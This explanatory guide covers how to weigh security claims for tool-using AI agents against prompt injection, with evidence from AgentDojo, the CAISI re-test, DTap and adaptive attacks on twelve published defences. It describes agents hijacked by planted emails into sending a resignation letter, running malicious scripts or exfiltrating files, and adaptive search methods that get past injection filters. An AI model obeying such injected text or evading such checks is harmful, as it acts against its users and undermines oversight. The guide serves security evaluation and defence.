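# How to judge safety assurances for AI agents that read private data, use tools and take in untrusted content

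## What a safety assurance claims and how evidence supports it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as sending email or running code, over several steps. The software around the model, called the harness, runs its tool calls and holds the permissions, approvals and filters. A safety assurance is a claim that such a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use, together with the evidence offered for it: benchmark scores, tests in which people or programs try to make the system fail, tracing of data to its source, human approval, and logs. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security, respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that worry about those threats holds back adoption, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

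The most important threat here is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an outsider could have written or altered make the agent act against its user. Some sources call it "indirect prompt injection" or "agent hijacking". Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, in which a user directly tricks a model into saying something its vendor doesn't want it to say. In the kind of prompt injection discussed here, the user is the victim and may never see the injected text.

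### One task, with and without a hostile email

An assistant like Email-Bot, the hypothetical agent in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), reads new mail from anyone, searches its owner's older mail for context and sends replies. Before a holiday, the owner asks it for an out-of-office reply. The harness adds this request after the developer's standing instructions and passes the whole text to the model. The model produces a tool call, structured output that requests the unread messages. The harness fetches the messages, appends them to the text and passes it back to the model, which drafts a reply and calls the tool that sends it.

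OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration of much the same task with the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The inbox contained one planted message, which instructed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent came across the message while doing the task, treated it as authoritative and sent the letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses discovered this one before any outsider was known to have used it. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks.

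In that story, the tools for reading and sending mail both worked. The mistake was to assume that the model would treat the text of an email only as information.

That assumption can also fail without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client, told the model never to act on requests found inside emails, and asked for a summary. One friendly email asked its human reader to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it.

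### Why the model cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart

A language model receives the developer's rules, the owner's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). Developers label each part with a role, such as "user" or "tool output", and train models to give some labels more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

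SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries solved it by having the application fix the structure of the command first, so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value. This solution does not carry over to language models, because natural language lacks SQL's fixed grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore argues that the separation between commands and data has to sit outside the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with privileges that somebody with fewer privileges can steer. Programmers can usually repair this flaw,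 but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair it in a language model.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence about the mechanism. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to detect the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then tested text that sounded like a user but carried the tool-output label. In four models, the classifiers still identified it as user text, with a probability of 76 to 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the injected command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so whether the largest models work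 the same way remains open.

Zverev and colleagues measured the behaviour from outside. Their dataset holds 9,160 cases, each with a harmless stray question that has a one-word answer. The researchers put the question once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the data, where it should not. The separation score is

separation = (cases answered as an instruction but not as data) ÷ (all cases answered as an instruction).

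Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Careful wording of the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, which still left hundreds of failures. Further training raised the average score of seven other models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of questions they answered when they *should* have answered fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. These models are from 2024 and their scores are out of date, but the measure is still useful. *ASIDE* (2025) applies it to a model architecture meant to build in the separation. None of these tests involved an attack, and the stray questions were about things like the name for a group of crows.

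*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further, claiming to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in architectures that map instructions and data into one shared space without enforced separation. Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only an attack success rate of exactly zero and leaves open how low the rate can go. OpenAI takes roughly this position on its own product. It expects that prompt injection will never be fully "solved", but that training and outside safeguards will keep lowering the risk. An honest assurance will therefore include a rate or rest on something other than the model.

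### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One alternative is to ask what a hijacked agent could reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. A hijacked agent with all three can send its owner's private data to an attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this particular kind of theft.

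Meta built its Agents Rule of Two on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

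The two schemes differ in the last condition. Meta's includes changing state, which means altering something that persists, such as by deleting a file, making a payment or accepting a meeting. An email assistant that can write only to its owner's colleagues has no external channel, so it falls outside the trifecta. It could still send the resignation letter, so it has property C under Meta's wording. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, writing as simonw (2025), accepted this point and said that his trifecta covers only data theft.

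For Email-Bot, Meta lists three ways to comply. The agent may read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It may run without any sensitive data, which removes B but makes an email assistant much less useful. Or it may send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. Some of these options are weaker than others. A trusted sender can forward a stranger's text. The chief executive is presumably a trusted recipient, so the recipient list alone would let the resignation through, and only the person checking the draft could stop it.

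Willison later updated *New prompt injection papers* to point out a larger gap. A diagram accompanying the rule marked the pair A and C as "safe", but an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Meta's text limits the rule to the most severe consequences of prompt injection and warns against treating compliance as sufficient. The rule is best read as a minimum. Its advantage as a basis for assurance is that an inspector can check most of it by looking at what the harness permits, without predicting what the model will do.

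### What a testable claim has to name

"The agent is safe" is compatible with any test result whatever. If an attack succeeds, the seller can reply that the attack was unrealistic, or that the product has changed since, or that the damage was minor. A claim becomes testable when it names the system version, the use, the threat model, the harm and the tolerated rate. For the email assistant it might read:

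> Version 4.2, set up to summarise and answer office mail, will send private mail to an unapproved address in response to fewer than 1 in 10,000 hostile emails. This assumes the attacker can email the owner but has no access to the account.

The threat model is the part that describes who the attacker is, what they know and control, and what they want. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a company deploying agents should have a threat model that connects the authorised task, the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority the agent can exercise. If the attacker is instead a colleague with access to shared documents, a test that used only emails no longer covers the claim. The claim must define the harm just as carefully. The invented claim above concerns theft, so forged resignation letters would not contradict it.

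Willison complains that vendors of protective filters advertise that they catch "95% of attacks", which he calls a failing grade in web security. If each hostile email has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sends twenty has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, that at least one works. If each email's chance is 1 in 10,000, the figure is about 0.2%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who learns from failures does better and one who repeats a failed message probably does worse. Even so, a buyer can learn very little from a percentage without knowing whether it is per email, per campaign or per year. David C writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

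### Claims about a model and claims about a system

Whether the owner's mail ends up with a stranger depends on the whole system, including the harness, the permissions, the approvals and the people who give them, and not only on how often the model follows hostile instructions. Even a model that follows them often cannot email secrets to a stranger if the harness refuses every unapproved address. If a very resistant model has unlimited permissions, its failures will be rare but severe.

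OpenAI's enterprise guide uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm still possible with controls in place. Its example is an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. Requiring approval before each message is sent limits one way the agent could disclose the records, but the agent has already read them and may have another permitted way to disclose them.

Showing that each component is safe also does not show that the whole system is safe. In another of the guide's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. If the vendor is permitted and the amount is within the limit, each check passes, and the company is committed to a contract that nobody authorised the agent to enter. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy body, similarly argues that agents in a group can each comply with their rules while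 their interaction does harm. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known case of separate checks failing to secure the whole system.

### Evidential weight

How far should a piece of evidence change one's belief in a claim? The standard answer from probability theory is a ratio:

evidential weight = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the claim is false).

The odds one should give the claim after seeing the evidence are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this weight. A weight of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The numerator alone, which is how well a good system does on the test, isn't enough to tell whether the odds should change.

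Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 email assistants are on the market, and that the security claim is true of 300 of them (the strong systems) and false of the other 700 (the weak ones). A buyer who knows only this should put the chance that a given product is strong at 30%. The seller reports that the product passed a test made from a fixed list of known attacks. Strong systems pass this test 98% of the time, and weak ones pass 90% of the time because their developers have also seen the list. So 294 strong systems and 630 weak ones pass. Strong systems make up 32% of those 924, so the test result should raise the buyer's estimate only from 30% to 32%.

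A different test gives skilled attackers a week to revise their attacks against each product. Only 80% of strong systems pass this harder test, but just 5% of weak ones do.

| | Fixed list of known attacks | A week of revised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong systems that pass | 98% | 80% |
| Weak systems that pass | 90% | 5% |
| Evidential weight of a pass | 1.09 | 16 |
| Belief after a pass (30% before) | 32% | 87% |
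| Belief after a failure (30% before) | 8% | 8% |

The bottom row shows that failing the easy test is as strong a sign of a bad product as failing the hard one. An easy test is therefore a reasonable way to reject bad products, but passing it is a poor reason to trust a product. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. Passing ten *independent* tests, each with a weight of 1.09, would bring the buyer's confidence to about 50%, but ten lists of well-known attacks are not independent, because a system that has learned to recognise the attacks on the first list will recognise most of those on the others.

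Nobody knows these percentages for a real product, and the denominator is usually harder to estimate. Experiments sometimes give some idea of it. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent that had access to a secret file. Standard prompt injections succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts against all but one of the models. An attack that exploited the models' tendency to judge a speaker by style succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts against every model. Vulnerable models could therefore get near-perfect scores on the standard test, so such a score was very weak evidence for any claim about new attacks.

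### Five questions to put to any evidence

Each of these questions is about something that can move the ratio closer to 1 or make it apply to a different claim from the one being made.

1. Does it test the claim made? A score for refusing harmful requests from users is evidence about jailbreaks. The email assistant's owner is asking for nothing harmful, so the score has little bearing on whether a stranger's message can redirect the assistant. The same goes for a test of data theft when the claim also covers unwanted actions.

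2. Would it have failed if the claim were false? This is the denominator. The way to estimate it is to find out what known weak systems score on the same test, and whether the attackers could change their approach after seeing the defence.

3. Who produced it? A seller need not lie to mislead. If a weak system passes any one test 10% of the time, and the seller runs twenty independent tests and publishes the best, the chance of having at least one pass to publish is 88%. An outside tester, or a commitment to publish every result before the tests begin, removes that choice. On the other hand, a developer can often test harder than outsiders can: OpenAI's automated attacker could see the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to external users.

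4. Does it still apply to the current version? OpenAI replaced the model in Atlas's agent after its internal attacks succeeded. Results from the old model, good or bad, became weaker evidence about the product on that day. Changes to tools or permissions have the same effect even if the model stays put, and the enterprise guide accordingly wants every threat model to record what will trigger a new review.

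5. Does it cover the whole system? A test of the bare model leaves out the harness, and a test of the send button leaves out every other way for data to leave. For the email assistant, a tester has to put a hostile message in a real inbox, with the permissions that customers will actually grant, and follow it through to what gets sent, deleted or signed.

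## AgentDojo and the US government's re-test of it

Safety assurances often cite a low score on a benchmark, a shared set of tests that anyone can run against an agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that researchers still use and extend. It measures whether an agent can do office, travel and banking chores while reading text that strangers wrote to redirect it.

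### How the benchmark works

AgentDojo has four simulated environments. One, called Workspace, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The others imitate the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each contains made-up data and the tools to read and change it.

A test case pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. In Workspace, the user might ask how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants a security code sent to an outside address. The software plants the attacker's instruction in content that an outsider could have written and that the agent will read during the user's task, such as the body of an email. The agent then chooses its own tool calls until it stops.

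In AgentDojo, one function checks whether the user's task succeeded and another checks whether the attacker's did, mostly by looking at what changed in the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code instead of a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging it.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Each user task meets every injection task from its own environment. For Workspace, Slack, Travel and Banking in that order, this gives

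(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security cases.

The benchmark reports three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks;
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

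### The re-test of January 2025

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. The figures are out of date, but the design of the re-test is still worth copying.

On AgentDojo's existing attacks, this model was among the most resistant. CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs and extending the benchmark. The resulting code, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, also leaves out some low-quality tasks. The staff then added three kinds of harm that AgentDojo had not covered: running a program from an untrusted address on the user's computer, sending out the user's data in bulk, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently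 complied with instructions to do each of these. The original benchmark could not have tested for the first, because none of its four environments gave the agent a command line.

CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute on new attacks designed for this model. The team developed them on a random subset of Workspace's user tasks and tested them on held-out user tasks, because an attack tuned to one task may exploit a quirk of that task and fail on others. On the held-out tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

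Only the attacks changed between the two figures, so the 11% was weak evidence of how well the agent would resist attackers who adapt. New attacks have since shown that many published defences are also weaker than their original tests suggested.

### What an average hides

CAISI also looked separately at five injection tasks: sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, downloading and running a malicious script, sending out a two-factor authentication code, sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and emailing out the user's five largest files before deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

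The average success rate over these tasks was 57%. Sending the harmless email counts as much in that average as running the script, which could give the attacker control of the computer. The table below shows how this affects a developer's progress report, using invented success rates chosen to average 57%.

| Injected task | Before | After a fix for the email | After a fix for the script |
|---|---|---|---|
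| Harmless email | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Malicious script | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Authentication code | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Phishing emails | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| File theft and ransom | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| **Average** | **57%** | **39%** | **39%** |

Either fix lets the developer report that attack success fell by almost a third. The first leaves the user about as exposed as before.

In CAISI's real results, the script task had both a high success rate and severe consequences. Large-scale data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warned against dismissing it because a single success would do so much damage. Estimating risk from success rates also requires knowing how often attackers try for each goal and how much damage each success does. Taking a plain average treats both as equal for every goal. To judge the claim about private mail in the previous section, a buyer would want separate rates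 for the authentication code and the stolen files, and could ignore the harmless email.

The 57% also came from a single attempt at each attack. A model's output varies between runs, and when CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

### What a score can support

A benchmark is useful for proving that a weakness exists. If the agent ran the script in the test, it can be made to run a script, however artificial the test was. A benchmark is also useful for detecting regressions, and here it helps that the attacks stay the same. A developer who runs them before every release will notice if their success rate jumps from 2% to 15%.

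Comparing products is harder, partly because the results must come from the same version of AgentDojo. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 has 949 cases. All of the added cases are in Workspace, which grew from 240 cases to 560, partly because AgentDojo's maintainers adopted the US staff's data-theft tasks. Workspace now makes up 59% of the cases, up from 38%. A hypothetical agent that falls for 20% of attacks in Workspace and 60% elsewhere would have an overall rate of 45% on the old version and 36% on the new one.

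Where the hostile text enters matters even more. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models on AgentDojo with the same hostile text in two places. One was the output of a tool, which is the usual test, and the other was the description that tells the model what the tool is for. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the text was placed. Attack success against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% to 74.6% when the text moved to the description, while for GPT-4.1 it fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. These are extreme cases, and for the median model the usual test understated the worse of the two rates by only 1.4 percentage points. But a buyer choosing between two products can't know in advance whether one of them is an extreme case. The usual test may be enough if the email assistant's developer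 wrote all its tool descriptions, but it isn't enough if customers can install tools from strangers.

A benchmark cannot show that an agent will very rarely fail in real use. Even if an agent resisted all 949 attacks, and those were independent random draws from the attacks it will meet, the result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks succeed. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take roughly 30,000 attacks with no successes. The benchmark's attacks are also far from independent, because they reuse a few dozen attacker goals, usually with the same wording around them.

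### Security that comes from failing the task

An attack success rate means little without the share of tasks the agent completes, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured both for several defences on a GPT-4o agent. Without a defence, the agent completed 83% of AgentDojo's user tasks when nobody attacked, and 58% of attacks succeeded. A detector that screens tool outputs for injections cut attack success to 8%, but the agent then completed only 41% of tasks. On another benchmark, τ-bench, the same detector stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 52% to 7%. Repeating the user's request after each tool call did not reduce task completion on AgentDojo, but 28% of attacks still succeeded.

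Incompetence can have the same effect as a strict filter. For an attack to count, the agent has to obey the hostile instruction and then carry it out correctly:

attack success rate = P(agent obeys) × P(agent completes the attacker's task, if it obeys).

An agent that obeys 60% of hostile instructions but can complete only 15% of the attackers' tasks scores 9%. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and said a likely reason was that weaker models could fail at the attackers' tasks even when they obeyed. An assurance based on a weak model's low score might therefore no longer hold after the developer upgrades the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that, to check for this, AgentDojo can give the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request, which shows whether the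 agent can do it at all.

Caution produces a less obvious version of the problem. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under AgentDojo's default prompt. The researchers read the records and found that the agent often put off financial actions that the user had not fully specified. They then switched to a prompt telling it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. A bank's customer may want an agent to put off an unclear payment. But the first result came from an agent that was free to do so, and a company that tells the same model to act without asking for clarification cannot rely on it.

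### Faults in the scoring and the scenarios

Some scores are wrong because of faults in the benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo cases in which the planted text overwrote information the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay. No agent could complete those tasks, however well it resisted the attack. In another case, the agent had to send a colleague a summary, but the check required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent the right summary and one further message failed. After repairs, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72%. A fault in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, distorted scores much more. Its software added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 74%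 to 9%.

Scoring errors can also make an agent look safer than it is. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks counts as successful only if the agent both books the most expensive hotel in Paris and emails the user's personal information to the attacker. The recorded success rate against GPT-4o was 0%, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two. Either action alone harms the user, but the score doesn't count it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five benchmarks and found that four rely mainly on yes-or-no checks of this kind, which it predicts will miss many successful attacks.

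Narrow scenarios are another problem. One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested has the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted data. This reduced attack success to 7.5%, largely because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. The tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of cases. The email assistant from the previous section needs to send mail to do its job, so an attack that involves sending mail always falls in that 17%, and the assistant's owner can learn very little from the 7.5% figure.

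By 2025 AgentDojo's standard attacks had also become too easy for some defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second language model to remove suspicious instructions from each tool output before the agent saw it. This simple filter brought attack success on AgentDojo to 0%. The published figure for PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model, was 0.47%, so the benchmark was of little use for comparing the two. The researchers then tested both in the Slack environment with a series of harder attacks, ending with ones revised against the defence. These succeeded against the simple filter in 30% of cases and against PromptArmor in 75.5%.

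AgentDojo's cases are public, so a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by collecting them with other web data. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ruled this out for their GPT-4o agent because its training data ends in October 2023 and AgentDojo came out in June 2024. The same reasoning doesn't work for models trained on later data. This doesn't show that any developer has trained on the cases, but an assurance that quotes an AgentDojo score for a recent model should explain how the developer kept the cases out of its training data.

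### How newer benchmarks try to repair this

Some 2026 benchmarks keep AgentDojo's basic design and replace its weak parts. *AgentDyn* (2026) has open-ended tasks in which the agent must revise its plan according to what it finds, which should be harder for any defence that fixes the list of tools in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed attacks with ones that a program adapts to the agent and defence under test. PIGuard, a purpose-built injection detector, blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also withstood the adapted attacks.

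Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they leave open. A user can specify everything ("send Anna the March report"), name the action but leave the details to a document ("pay this bill"), or leave even the action open ("deal with whatever is in my inbox"). Attacks succeeded far more often on the third kind of task, where following instructions in a stranger's text is close to what the user requested. People buy email assistants largely for such open-ended requests, so a test made up of precise requests will understate the assistants' risk.

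*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of scenarios. It imitates more than 50 real services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, across 14 domains. Hostile text can arrive through the data in these services, through tool descriptions, through "skills" (packaged instructions that an agent loads), or through combinations of them. The benchmark has 2,806 harmless tasks, 1,998 in which a third party attacks the user, and 1,878 in which the user is the attacker. Code written for each attack checks what happened in the simulated service. Some agents carried out the harmful action and then refused, so a judge that looked only at the final reply could have scored them as safe.

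The results below are for attacks by third parties, in eight combinations of harness and model.

| Harness and model | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 83.3% |
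| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent under both threat models, but in their results OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against third parties. The newest model in the table is GPT-5.5, so the results describe the agents of early 2026.

GPT-5.2 appears twice, with nearly the same utility but attack success of 46.7% in one harness and 35.6% in the other, so a score for it is incomplete without the harness. The last column shows why GPT-OSS-120B's fairly low attack success is weak evidence of security. In customer-relationship software, it had the lowest attack success of the eight, at 9.3%, but completed only 4.2% of the harmless tasks.

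Someone choosing a model for office email by its overall average could still easily make the wrong choice. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 has the best overall figure, but attacks on it succeeded 42.4% of the time in the workflow domain, which is probably the closest to an email assistant's work. OpenClaw with the older GPT-5.2 did better there, at 26.1%.

The table measures how well attacks on one agent transfer to others, not how often attacks succeed in the real world. Chen and colleagues optimised the attacks against an agent that ran GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's harness, and kept only those that worked. The three set-ups that share that harness may therefore look worse than they would have if the researchers had started with a different one. The attacks are far more varied than AgentDojo's but, like AgentDojo's, they are fixed, and developers can train against them now that the platform is open source.

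## Twelve published defences attacked again

AgentDojo's standard attacks are static, meaning that their developers finalised them before knowing which defence they would face. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the attack in response to the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

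Computer vision researchers had already learned this lesson while trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. Variants of simple, well-known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests in that field were a decade ago. Most of today's tests either replay a fixed list of old attacks or run a generic attack program without adapting it to the defence.

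### Four kinds of defence

Prompting defences add text around what the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text comes from which source. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model keeps following it. Against these two defences, static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Sandwiching is designed for cases where the attacker's goal competes with the user's, so it doesn't help when the model takes the attacker's request to be a step in the user's task. A third prompting defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

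Training defences fine-tune the model on example attacks, on the assumption that it will then resist new ones. MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. Their attacks on StruQ and on Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, succeeded in every case they tried.

Filtering defences use a separate model to classify text as safe or hostile before it reaches the agent or after it leaves. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, adaptive attacks got past three of these detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) at least 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. These filters rely on hostile text looking hostile, but many of the successful injections did not, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

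Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the word doesn't come back, the detector has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. The attackers evaded this check every time. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction probably came from the untrusted data. MELON's developers assumed that a hijacked agent would repeat the injected tool call in the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew its design.

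### How the attacks worked

All of the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate injections, scores them by how the target responds, selects the most promising, and updates its approach before proposing more. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with gradients computed from inside the model, with reinforcement learning, with a search guided by a language model, and with more than 500 people who competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

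The attacks on agents relied mainly on the search, which was allowed up to 800 queries to break each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The researchers checked the successes by hand because automated attacks sometimes score well without achieving their goal.

The table shows the results of the search attack on defences that can be added to any model. The static attack is one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked.

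| Defence | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
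| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, such as CaMeL, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. Five members of the team had also worked on CaMeL. The omission is reasonable, but it means the study provides no evidence about enforcing security outside the model, the approach that recent research is converging on according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

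### Why a near-zero static score has little weight

Suppose a seller puts PromptGuard in front of GPT-5 Mini, runs the static attack and reports that it never succeeded. The report is true, but the same attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence. The static attack succeeded 0% of the time against all eight set-ups, while adaptive attacks broke between 47% and 81% of the scenarios. The claim that adaptive attacks rarely succeed was therefore false for all eight, yet all eight passed the static test. This puts the chance of passing when the claim is false, which is the denominator of the evidential weight, close to 1. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so the weight of a pass cannot be much more than 1. Eight set-ups built on one model are a small sample, but they give no reason to treat a static score of 0% as strong evidence for the claim.

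A 0% attack success rate is slightly stronger evidence for a defence when the same attack succeeds against the undefended model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard and MELON scored 0% against the static attack. They also had the two lowest success rates for adaptive attacks, but those rates were still 71% and 89%.

In the detailed results, the 1% for Spotlighting comes from adding it to MetaSecAlign's model, which had already been trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. A seller who reports a defence's score without the undefended model's score may be crediting the defence with the model's own resistance or the weakness of the attack.

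Li and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, offer an explanation for the gap between static and adaptive results. They found that defences often react to surface patterns typical of attacks rather than to the intent behind the text. A static test repeats those patterns, so a defence that has learned only them passes, but an adaptive attacker can reword the attack without changing its goal.

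### Why a strong test can only fail to break a defence

A failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this method and budget, didn't find a weakness. Nasr and colleagues therefore write that empirical tests cannot prove a defence robust. The strongest evidence such tests can provide is that people tried as hard as possible to break the defence and failed.

In their comparison of people and software, both attempted 29 scenarios. The software's search, though a strong attack, succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. A developer who had run only the search would have recorded about nine breakable scenarios, or 31%, as secure. If those 29 are typical, a scenario that nobody can break is at most 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2, times as likely to survive the search as a breakable one. Survival would therefore raise a buyer's confidence that nobody can break the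 scenario from 30% to no more than 58%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Several independent runs would probably have found more attacks and made the search a better test, but failing to find an attack still wouldn't prove security.

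### Is the attacker realistic?

A seller might reply that real attackers are weaker than the ones Nasr and colleagues assume. Their attacker has a lot of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence, while most people who email an assistant have neither.

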